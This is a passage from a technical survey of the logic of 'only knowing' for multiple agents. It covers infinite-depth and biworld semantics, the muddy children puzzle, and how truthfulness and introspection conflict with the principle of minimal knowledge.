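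Even with this repair, the equivalence is false. In the 2010 logic, all Ava knows can be that p is not all Ben knows (O_A ¬O_B p). With infinite sequences this is impossible, because her state has to contain all its limits, as in the canonical model of K45.

### The muddy children

Belle and Lakemeyer use their logic to derive the solution to the muddy children puzzle from what the children know at the start. Take two children, Ava and Ben, who are both muddy, and write m_A and m_B for these facts. After the father's announcement, all that Ava knows is supposed to be that Ben is muddy, that Ben knows whether she is muddy, and that it is common knowledge that at least one of them is:

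O_A (m_B ∧ (K_B m_A ∨ K_B ¬m_A) ∧ C (m_A ∨ m_B)).

The assumption about Ben is the same with the names exchanged. When the father asks the children whether they know that they are muddy, both say no. Belle and Lakemeyer prove that both children then know that they are muddy. For n muddy children, this takes n − 1 such rounds.

As stated, the theorem holds only because its assumptions are contradictory. The formula inside O_A is satisfiable and doesn't settle everything Ava knows, so applying O_A to it produces a contradiction. The same assumptions therefore also imply that both children know they are clean.

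The reasoning in the proof is mostly sound, however, and does not need O_A.

1. K_A K_B (m_A ∨ m_B). From the common knowledge.
2. K_A (K_B ¬m_A → K_B m_B). From line 1, since Ben can draw the conclusion.
3. K_A ¬K_B m_B. Ava has heard Ben's answer.
4. K_A ¬K_B ¬m_A. From lines 2 and 3.
5. K_A (K_B m_A ∨ K_B ¬m_A). Ava knows that Ben can see her.
6. K_A K_B m_A. From lines 4 and 5.
7. K_A m_A. From line 6, if Ava knows that Ben is right.

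Belle and Lakemeyer justify line 7 by considering only truthful models, where the real truth assignment is among those that each agent considers possible. This guarantees that the children are not mistaken about the mud, but not that Ava takes Ben's beliefs to be true, or even that she is right about what he believes. The problem is easily fixed by replacing "Ben knows whether Ava is muddy" with "if Ava is clean, Ben knows that she is clean, and if she is muddy, he knows that she is muddy". Line 7 then follows directly from line 4.

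O_A was supposed to imply the children's ignorance, which most accounts have to list separately. For the puzzle to work, Ava must not know at the start that she is muddy, so that she can truthfully answer no. With A's state held fixed, O_A does imply that she doesn't know, because her assumption leaves open whether she is muddy.

The treatment of announcements would still need work. To model an announcement of φ, Belle and Lakemeyer intersect the current state, level by level, with a state in which all that each agent knows is φ ∧ C φ. Under their clause there is usually no such state. A repaired clause allows one, but each triple in Ava's levels records what she knows, so two states in which she has different knowledge share no triples. After the intersection, Ava would consider no situation possible and would believe everything, including both that she is muddy and that she is clean.

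### The limit problem without introspection

Van Hertum's doctoral thesis at KU Leuven, *New Language Constructs and Inferences for the Knowledge Base Paradigm* (2016), separates the effect of infinite depth from that of introspection. Its worlds are similar to Belle and Lakemeyer's sequences, but without the condition on an agent's own entry, so neither introspection axiom holds. Even so, it is impossible for an agent to only know that p is not common knowledge (O_A ¬C p).

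The argument works even with a single agent A. In that case, C p means that A knows p, knows that it knows p, and so on. Suppose that O_A ¬C p is true at w.

1. For each k, there is a world where p is true, A knows p to k levels, but this fails at level k + 1. C p is false there, so A considers the world possible.
2. Up to depth k, this world is indistinguishable from one where A knows p at every level.
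3. So every finite stage of the world where A knows p at every level is among the stages that A considers possible.
4. A's knowledge at w consists only of such finite stages, so A considers the complete world possible too.
5. C p is true in the complete world, so A does not know ¬C p after all.

Van Hertum also shows that O_A ¬C p is unsatisfiable in the 2015 logic, with a proof credited to Belle. If all Ava knows is ¬C p, she must consider possible a state in which she knows p but p is not common knowledge. Whether p is common knowledge doesn't depend on the real facts, so she must consider that state possible together with every truth assignment. She therefore considers every truth assignment possible. But in that state she considers only p-worlds possible, and by introspection her knowledge there is the same as her actual knowledge, which is a contradiction. That argument already contains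 the error that Cramer and colleagues reported seven years later. Applied to p instead of ¬C p, it would have shown that O_A p is unsatisfiable.

If we hold A's state fixed, O_A ¬C p is satisfiable for introspective agents, and it describes an agent that knows nothing. Such an agent does not know p, knows that it does not know p, and can conclude that p is not common knowledge. The limit problem then affects formulas about other agents, such as O_A ¬K_B C p.

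### Going beyond the finite levels

Adding levels after all the finite ones does not avoid limits, because it leads to new ones. Ordinal numbers index these levels. They begin with 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by ω, the first infinite ordinal, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. The ordinal ω·2 comes after all of these, and ω² comes after ω·2, ω·3, ω·4 and so on. Ordinals such as ω, ω·2 and ω², which have no immediate predecessor, are limit ordinals. A world of limit depth is a sequence of worlds of all smaller depths, each more precise than the one before. A world of depth ω + 1 can specify which worlds of depth ω an agent considers possible.

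Van Hertum defines worlds of every ordinal depth, and at each world a formula is true, false or unknown. It is unknown if the world is too shallow to determine whether it is true. This works well for knowledge (K) and common knowledge (C), because a formula that is true or false at some depth keeps that value at every greater depth.

Only knowing is an exception. Van Hertum considers a clause that makes O_A φ true at a given depth if the worlds that A considers possible at that depth are exactly the φ-worlds. In one of the thesis's examples, O_A (p ∨ q) is true in a world of depth 1 but false in a more precise world of depth 2. At depth 1, A has excluded only the truth assignment where p and q are both false. At depth 2, A has also excluded some worlds that differ only in what an agent knows.

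An alternative is to use two truth values and only worlds of one fixed depth, a large limit ordinal. This makes O_A ¬C p satisfiable if the depth is large enough, but no limit ordinal is large enough for every formula. For example, O_A ¬O_A ⊤, which says that all A knows is that it knows something, is unsatisfiable at every limit depth. The state where A knows nothing is a limit of states where A has excluded worlds only at deeper and deeper levels, so A cannot exclude only that state. Cramer and colleagues use O_A ¬O_A ⊥ as their example, but that formula is satisfiable even at depth ω, since O_A ⊥ is true only if A considers no world possible, and this is already settled at depth 1.

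### Biworlds

Cramer and colleagues solve the problem by recording what an agent excludes as well as what it considers possible. They call the resulting objects biworlds. A biworld of depth 0 is a truth assignment. A biworld of the next depth after μ consists of a truth assignment and, for each agent A, two sets of biworlds of depth μ:

- The possible set contains every biworld that has some more detailed version A considers possible.
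- The impossible set contains every biworld that has some more detailed version A considers impossible.

Every biworld of depth μ must be in at least one of the two sets. It can be in both only if it has more than one extension to the next depth, since otherwise A would have to consider the same thing both possible and impossible. A biworld with only one such extension is called completed.

The simplest case has one agent and one atom p. There are two truth assignments, and each can be in the possible set, the impossible set or both. This gives 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, and since p can be actually true or false, there are 18 biworlds of depth 1. The table shows which of K_A p and M_A p are true for each combination:

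| | ¬p: only possible | ¬p: only impossible | ¬p: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| p: only possible | M_A p | K_A p and M_A p | M_A p |
| p: only impossible | neither | K_A p | neither |
| p: both | neither | K_A p | neither |

O_A p is true in only one combination, where all p-worlds are possible and all others are impossible. In the bottom row of the same column, A knows more than p, because it has also excluded some p-worlds. If we tracked only the possible set, these two cases would look the same at depth 1, and O_A p could be true at that depth and false at a greater one. With both sets, any formula that is true or false at some depth keeps that value at all greater depths.

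Of the 18 biworlds, 8 are completed, meaning that neither truth assignment is in both sets. At depth 2, each completed biworld has two options and each of the other 10 has three. This gives 2 × 2⁸ × 3¹⁰, or about 30 million, biworlds.

### Why depth ω² + 1 is enough

Cramer and colleagues assign each formula a modal depth. Atoms have depth 0, K_A and M_A add 1, and C raises the depth to the next limit ordinal. So C p has depth ω, K_A C p has depth ω + 1 and C K_A C p has depth ω·2. A biworld settles every formula whose modal depth is at most its own. Since a formula contains only finitely many operators, its depth is below ω², so a biworld of depth ω² settles every formula. Van Hertum had found the same bound for formulas without O_A and proved that no depth ω·k is enough for all of them, because formulas with more nested C operators can remain unsettled.

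The extra level is needed because a biworld of depth ω² is a sequence, and its stages do not always separate the set of biworlds an agent considers possible from the set it considers impossible. Cramer and colleagues give an example at depth ω, where an agent considers only one biworld possible, the one it is in. At every finite stage, this biworld looks the same as others that the agent excludes, so each stage is in both sets. The complete biworld then also appears to be in both sets, although it has only one extension. One level later the sets are disjoint, and the agent considers that biworld possible and all others impossible.

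Cramer and colleagues therefore define a world as a completed biworld of depth ω² + 1. Any set of biworlds of depth ω² can then be A's possible set, with the rest in the impossible set, so A is not forced to include any limits. From this they prove their main theorem, that O_A φ is satisfiable for every φ in the language.

1. Every biworld of depth ω² settles φ. Put those where φ is true in A's possible set and all others in the impossible set.
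2. The two sets are disjoint and together contain everything, so this defines a world.
3. A considers possible exactly the worlds where φ is true, so O_A φ is true.
4. If O_A φ is true in any other world, A's two sets there must be the same.

A's state is therefore unique for every φ, although the facts and the other agents' states can vary. For ¬C p, the impossible set contains exactly the biworlds where p is common knowledge. Cramer and colleagues write that, with one agent and one atom, there are only two of these at depth ω. They overlook the biworlds where A considers nothing possible and C p is trivially true, but the theorem does not depend on the count.

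They also prove principle (M) for all formulas, and the usual axioms for C. The table compares the four approaches:

| | Finite depth (2010) | Infinite sequences (2015) | Infinite sequences, A's state fixed | Biworlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O_A p satisfiable | yes | no | yes | yes |
| O_A (p ∧ C p) satisfiable | no C in the language | no | yes | yes |
| O_A ¬O_B p satisfiable | yes | no | no | yes |
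| O_A ¬K_B C p satisfiable | no C in the language | no | no | yes |
| Introspection | positive and negative | positive and negative | positive and negative | neither |

The main theorem concerns agents to whom none of the three axioms applies. The result depends on this because, as shown earlier, an agent who only knows a plain fact cannot satisfy either introspection axiom under the unrestricted principle (M).

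Biworlds remove the problem with limits, and holding A's state fixed removes the problem with introspection. The two remedies look compatible, since one could leave A's own knowledge out of A's two sets, as in the 2010 structures, and still record what A excludes. Cramer and colleagues do not try this combination.

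## What happens when knowledge must also be true?

Most of the logics of only knowing described so far satisfy K45, so their agents can have false beliefs. For K_A to mean knowledge in the strict sense, we have to add truthfulness.

Requiring knowledge to be true changes little for a single agent. In Levesque's logic, an agent in the situation (W, w) is truthful if the real world w belongs to W. O_A p makes W the set of p-worlds, so if Ava is truthful and only knows that the first card is red, then it is red. More generally, if O_A φ is true, then w is in W exactly when φ is true, so an agent who only knows φ is right about everything it knows as long as φ is true.

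Truthfulness rules out only the empty state, and with it O_A ⊥, because any member of W can serve as the real world. The formulas that a single agent can only-know are therefore the same in S5 as in KD45.

Truthfulness defeats the purpose of default rules. An agent who only knows that Tweety flies unless the agent knows otherwise concludes that Tweety flies. If the agent's knowledge must also be true, O_A (¬K_A ¬f → f) entails f, where f means that Tweety flies, so Tweety must fly whenever an agent is in that state. Likewise, someone who only knows that he would know if he had an older brother cannot have one.

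### Excluded worlds

Truthfulness cannot simply join Levesque's axioms, because his rule of necessitation also applies to N_A, the operator for the worlds that A excludes.

1. K_A p → p. Truthfulness.
2. N_A (K_A p → p). From line 1 by necessitation for N_A.
3. K_A p → N_A K_A p. A4.
4. K_A p → N_A p. From lines 2 and 3 by A3.
5. N_A p → ¬K_A p. A5, since ¬p is consistent.
6. ¬K_A p. From lines 4 and 5.

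The same proof works for every objective formula that could be false, so A would know nothing but tautologies.

The mistake is in line 2. When we evaluate a formula at an excluded world, we hold A's state fixed, and A may have excluded that world because p is false there. K_A p is then true at that world even though p is false. Truthfulness has to hold at the real world, and it holds automatically at the worlds A considers possible, but it must be allowed to fail at the excluded worlds. The simplest repair is to apply necessitation for N_A only to theorems whose proofs do not use truthfulness.

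### Only knowing that one knows p or knows q

Cramer and colleagues' account of only knowing avoids this difficulty because A's knowledge can vary from world to world, but it has a different one, which they illustrate with the formula K_A p ∨ K_A q.

1. O_A (K_A p ∨ K_A q). Assumption.
2. K_A (K_A p ∨ K_A q). From line 1 by the definition of O_A.
3. K_A p ∨ K_A q. From line 2 by truthfulness.
4. K_A p ∨ K_A q does not entail p. At some world, A knows q and p is false.
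5. ¬K_A p. From lines 1 and 4 by (M).
6. ¬K_A q. By the same argument with p and q exchanged.

Line 3 contradicts lines 5 and 6. The derivation uses neither introspection axiom, so truthfulness alone is incompatible with the requirement that O_A φ be satisfiable for every φ. Cramer and colleagues regard this as less serious than the conflict with negative introspection, and they are right that M_A φ remains satisfiable. For example, an agent who knows nothing knows at most K_A p ∨ K_A q.

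The formula had already failed in Levesque's logic, and it is the standard example of a dishonest formula in Halpern and Moses's account. Whether it fails depends on whether an agent can be wrong about its own knowledge:

| Axioms | Can O_A (K_A p ∨ K_A q) be true? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| none | yes | A wrongly believes that it knows p or knows q |
| 4 | yes | the same |
| T | no | what A knows about its own knowledge is true |
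| 4 and 5 | no | introspection has the same effect |

In the last row, K_A (K_A p ∨ K_A q) is equivalent to K_A p ∨ K_A q, so line 3 follows without truthfulness. An agent with both introspection axioms may be wrong about the cards but not about its own beliefs. The 2023 example is therefore a new problem only for agents that lack negative introspection.

Suppose instead that all Ava knows is that Ben knows that she knows p or knows q, written K_B (K_A p ∨ K_A q). This formula is A-objective because it describes Ben. If both agents can know only truths, it follows that Ava knows p or knows q. But the formula entails neither p nor q, so even the restricted principle (M) implies that she knows neither.

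### Two truthful agents

The restricted principle allowed introspective agents to only know something because it leaves out A's knowledge of its own state. But if whatever B knows must be true, even O_A p contradicts the principle. The proof for S5 uses the earlier result that if A does not know q, then A knows that B does not know that A knows q.

1. O_A p. Assumption.
2. ¬K_A q. From line 1 by restricted (M), since p does not entail q.
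3. K_A ¬K_B K_A q. From line 2, by negative introspection for A and truthfulness for B.
4. p does not entail ¬K_B K_A q. At some world, p is true and B knows that A knows q.
5. ¬K_A ¬K_B K_A q. From lines 1 and 4 by restricted (M).

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. The argument does not depend on A knowing p, so it also refutes M_A p and even O_A ⊤. In S5 with two agents, Ava cannot be completely ignorant, because she can learn something about Ben from her own ignorance.

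S4 has no negative introspection, but positive introspection leads to a similar result.

1. O_A p. Assumption.
2. K_A p. From line 1 by the definition of O_A.
3. K_A ¬K_B ¬K_A p. From line 2, by positive introspection for A and truthfulness for B.
4. p does not entail ¬K_B ¬K_A p. At some world, p is true and B knows that A does not know it.
5. ¬K_A ¬K_B ¬K_A p. From lines 1 and 4 by restricted (M).

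This argument needs line 2, so in S4 Ava can still know nothing at all.

An example with a single red card shows the S4 contradiction. Ben has to consider four combinations, since the card is red or black and Ava has or has not looked at it. His state is the set of combinations he considers possible, so there are 16 possible states. The card is red, so if Ben is truthful, his state must include at least one of the two combinations with a red card, which leaves 12 states. If Ava knew only that the card is red, the restricted principle would require her to consider all 12 possible. But she knows that she has looked, so she knows that a truthful Ben considers "red, and Ava has looked" possible. Only 8 of the 12 states include that combination. In the other 4, Ben knows that she does not know the card is red.

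### Why the restriction no longer works

Halpern and Lakemeyer proved that in K45 any consistent set of formulas about Ava's own state is compatible with any consistent set of A-objective formulas. This independence no longer holds when knowledge must be true. K_B K_A q is A-objective and consistent, and ¬K_A q is a consistent description of Ava's state, but if Ben's knowledge must be true, K_B K_A q implies K_A q, so the two formulas cannot both hold. *The Sources of Unknowability* gives a shorter example, that in S5 one agent cannot know p while another knows ¬p.

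Independence also fails for one truthful agent, since K_A p and ¬p are incompatible. This is harmless with one agent, because every world in W is compatible with A having the state W. With two agents, a state can contain a description that is incompatible with that state. For example, if Ava does not know q but considers it possible that Ben knows that she knows q, the description of Ben is incompatible with her state, because a truthful Ben can know only what is true.

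The failure also affects the axioms. Suppose we replace K45 with S5 in Halpern and Lakemeyer's version of A5, so that the axiom applies to every basic A-objective formula whose negation is consistent in S5.

1. ¬K_A q → K_A ¬K_A q ∧ N_A ¬K_A q. A4.
2. ¬K_A q → ¬K_B K_A q. Truthfulness for B.
3. ¬K_A q → K_A ¬K_B K_A q ∧ N_A ¬K_B K_A q. From lines 1 and 2 by monotonicity for K_A and N_A.
4. N_A ¬K_B K_A q → ¬K_A ¬K_B K_A q. A5, since K_B K_A q is consistent.
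5. K_A q. From lines 3 and 4.

The same proof gives K_A ¬q, so if A's knowledge must be true, q is both true and false. The one-agent logic became inconsistent in much the same way when A5 applied to formulas about A's own knowledge. Here A5 applies to A's knowledge indirectly, through B's knowledge.

Replacing truthfulness with a weaker-looking axiom may not help. Ding and colleagues consider KB5, which has symmetry and negative introspection but not truthfulness. In KB5, if an agent considers some world v possible at w, then w is accessible from v by symmetry, and therefore from itself by the Euclidean condition. So whatever the agent knows is true unless the agent considers no world possible. Both contradictions therefore return if Ava knows that Ben considers at least one world possible.

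### The conjecture about truthful, positively introspective agents

Cramer and colleagues conjecture that truthfulness and positive introspection are compatible with the weaker requirement that O_A φ be satisfiable for every φ that contains no operator for A. This requirement does not cover K_A p ∨ K_A q or K_B (K_A p ∨ K_A q), because both contain K_A.

The conjecture as stated is false when φ is ⊥, since no truthful agent knows a contradiction. It is still false if φ must be satisfiable, because the earlier contradiction between (M) and positive introspection refutes it when φ is p. Limiting (M) to A-objective formulas blocks the derivation of that contradiction, but not the S4 argument about Ben.

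O_A φ requires φ to entail K_A φ, and the only formulas without A's operator that meet this requirement are those true at every world. If φ is true at a world u and false at a world v, we can let A consider possible at u both v and every world A considers possible at v. Since φ does not contain A's operator, it stays true at u, but A no longer knows it there.

A more promising conjecture uses O_A K_A p instead of O_A p. This formula is true when A considers possible exactly the worlds where A knows p. For agents in S4, all the consequences of K_A p that caused trouble follow from K_A p but not from p. Ava then knows that she knows p and that Ben does not know that p is false, and both are consistent with (M).

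For formulas built from K alone, we can show that such a state exists whenever φ is satisfiable and contains no operator for A. The proof starts with an arbitrary finite list of formulas ψ₁, ..., ψₘ, none of which follows from K_A φ.

1. Choose a world u where φ is true.
2. For each ψᵢ, choose a world vᵢ where A knows φ and ψᵢ is false.
3. Add a new world x with the same atomic facts as u.
4. At x, let every other agent consider possible x itself and the worlds it considers possible at u.
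5. At x, let A consider possible x itself and every world it considers possible at any of the vᵢ.

The relations are still reflexive and transitive. Because φ does not mention A's knowledge, it is true at x, so A knows φ at x. A knows none of the ψᵢ, because it considers each vᵢ possible. Proofs are finite, so the result extends from finite lists to all the formulas that do not follow from K_A φ. Whether it also holds for formulas with only knowing and common knowledge remains open.

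The construction fails in S5 because accessibility must be symmetric. A would have to consider x and all the other vᵢ possible at each vᵢ, which might make ψᵢ true there.

### Why K45 suits many agents better than S5

In 1993, Halpern similarly concluded that K45 was a better setting than S5 for understanding the account of least knowledge he had developed with Moses. All of their one-agent results extend naturally to many agents for K45, but not for S5.

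Their method takes the union of all the states in which A knows φ, which causes difficulty in S5. Suppose that in one state Ava knows that both cards are red and considers it possible that Ben knows that she knows the second is red. In another state, she has seen only the first card. Combining these states gives an agent who does not know the colour of the second card, yet considers it possible that Ben knows that she does. K45 allows this state, since she may think that Ben is mistaken about her, but no agent can be in it in S5.

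A related test also shows the difference. It counts φ as honest if, whenever K_A φ entails that A knows ψ₁ or knows ψ₂, it entails one of the two. In S5 with two agents, the following formula is valid:

K_A q ∨ K_A ¬K_B K_A q.

Neither half is valid on its own, so even ⊤ fails the test. *A General Approach to Multi-Agent Minimal Knowledge* (van der Hoek and Thijsse, 2002) calls this test the disjunction property and gives a condition under which it agrees with two other definitions of minimal knowledge. One of these uses stable expansions that are minimal with respect to a chosen language. The choice of language and ordering leads to different notions of honesty in different logics. In S5, p has the disjunction property if ψ₁ and ψ₂ must be propositional formulas, but not if they may be any A-objective formulas.

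We can also minimise Ava's knowledge in stages. In the red card example, we first make her as ignorant as possible about the facts, given that she knows the card is red. Then we make her as ignorant as possible about Ben, given what she knows and does not know about the card. She ends up leaving open exactly the 8 sets compatible with her having looked. This is probably what most people mean by saying she only knows that the card is red. It satisfies (M) for propositional formulas, but not for A-objective formulas in general.

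### Can stable expansions help?

Cramer and colleagues suggested keeping negative introspection by replacing entailment in (M) with autoepistemic entailment, which uses Moore's stable expansions. Lakemeyer (1993), in *All They Know*, had already extended stable sets and stable expansions to many agents. Autoepistemic entailment looks like a natural way to handle Ava's conclusions about Ben, because an expansion may depend on what she does not believe. If she does not believe q, ¬K_A q becomes a premise, and ¬K_B K_A q then follows from Ben's truthfulness. Her conclusion is legitimate even though p alone does not entail it.

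A's own truthfulness causes the problem, because K_A ψ is also a premise for each belief ψ. Suppose we may use truthfulness to work out what follows from the premises, and let T be any consistent stable set that contains φ.

1. For every γ in T, K_A γ is one of the premises.
2. By truthfulness, γ follows from K_A γ. So everything in T follows from the premises.
3. T contains all the premises, because it is stable and contains φ.
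4. T contains K_A γ → γ for every γ. If γ is in T, the implication follows from γ, and otherwise it follows from ¬K_A γ.
5. So nothing outside T follows from the premises, and T is a stable expansion of φ.

Every belief therefore justifies itself. For example, an agent whose only premise is p ∨ q may believe p, since p follows from K_A p. The definition of an expansion was meant to exclude such an agent but no longer excludes any, so O_A φ would mean no more than K_A φ.

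Leaving out the premises K_A ψ and keeping only those about ignorance does not help in S5. Negative introspection recovers K_A p from the ignorance premises, as it does in nonmonotonic KD45, and truthfulness then gives p. In S4, which lacks negative introspection, K_A p cannot be recovered this way.

The suggested repair of (M) also fails because of the collapse. If every consistent stable set containing q is an expansion of q, then q autoepistemically entails only what every introspective agent who knows q also knows. Some of these agents know p and others do not, so q autoepistemically entails neither p nor ¬K_A p. The new version of (M) then implies that an agent who knows at most q knows neither p nor ¬K_A p, which again contradicts negative introspection.

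Justifying Ava's beliefs with Ben's truthfulness but not her own works only if Ben does not take her truthfulness for granted. If the logic guarantees that Ben knows K_A γ → γ, then K_A γ → γ follows from Ben's truthfulness, and Ava's beliefs justify themselves again. In S5, each agent's axioms are provable, so every agent knows them. An account based on stable expansions therefore has to justify Ava's beliefs in a weaker logic and then require them to be true.

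### Truth at the real world only

In 2015, Belle and Lakemeyer restricted their logic to what they call knowledge models. A pair (f, w), where f is a state and w is a truth assignment, is a knowledge model if w belongs to each agent's first level, the set of truth assignments that agent considers possible. They say that K_A φ → φ and C φ → φ are valid in these models.

Both claims are too strong, since the condition concerns only the truth assignment. Suppose a card is red and neither Ava nor Ben has looked at it, but each is certain that the other has. Both consider red possible, so this is a knowledge model. Ava therefore "knows" that Ben knows the colour, but he does not. If each also takes it to be common knowledge that the other has looked, then it is common belief that at least one of them knows the colour, though neither does. The condition guarantees K_A φ → φ only when φ contains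 no operator for another agent.

We can strengthen the definition by requiring every agent to consider the whole situation (f, w) possible, including what the other agents know. Then K_A φ → φ is true at (f, w) for every φ.

Even this version does not make truthfulness common knowledge, because it restricts only the situation we start from. In other situations that Ava considers possible, Ben may be wrong, so K_A (K_B p → p) is not valid. This caused the gap in Belle and Lakemeyer's solution to the muddy children puzzle.

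This weakness is an advantage for only knowing. Suppose the card is red and Ava only knows that it is, with her state held fixed as in the repaired clause for O_A. She considers every A-objective description with a red card possible, including the actual one, so everything she knows is true. She also considers it possible that Ben wrongly believes she knows q. The contradictions in S4 and S5 depend on her knowing that he cannot be wrong about this, which she does not know in these models.
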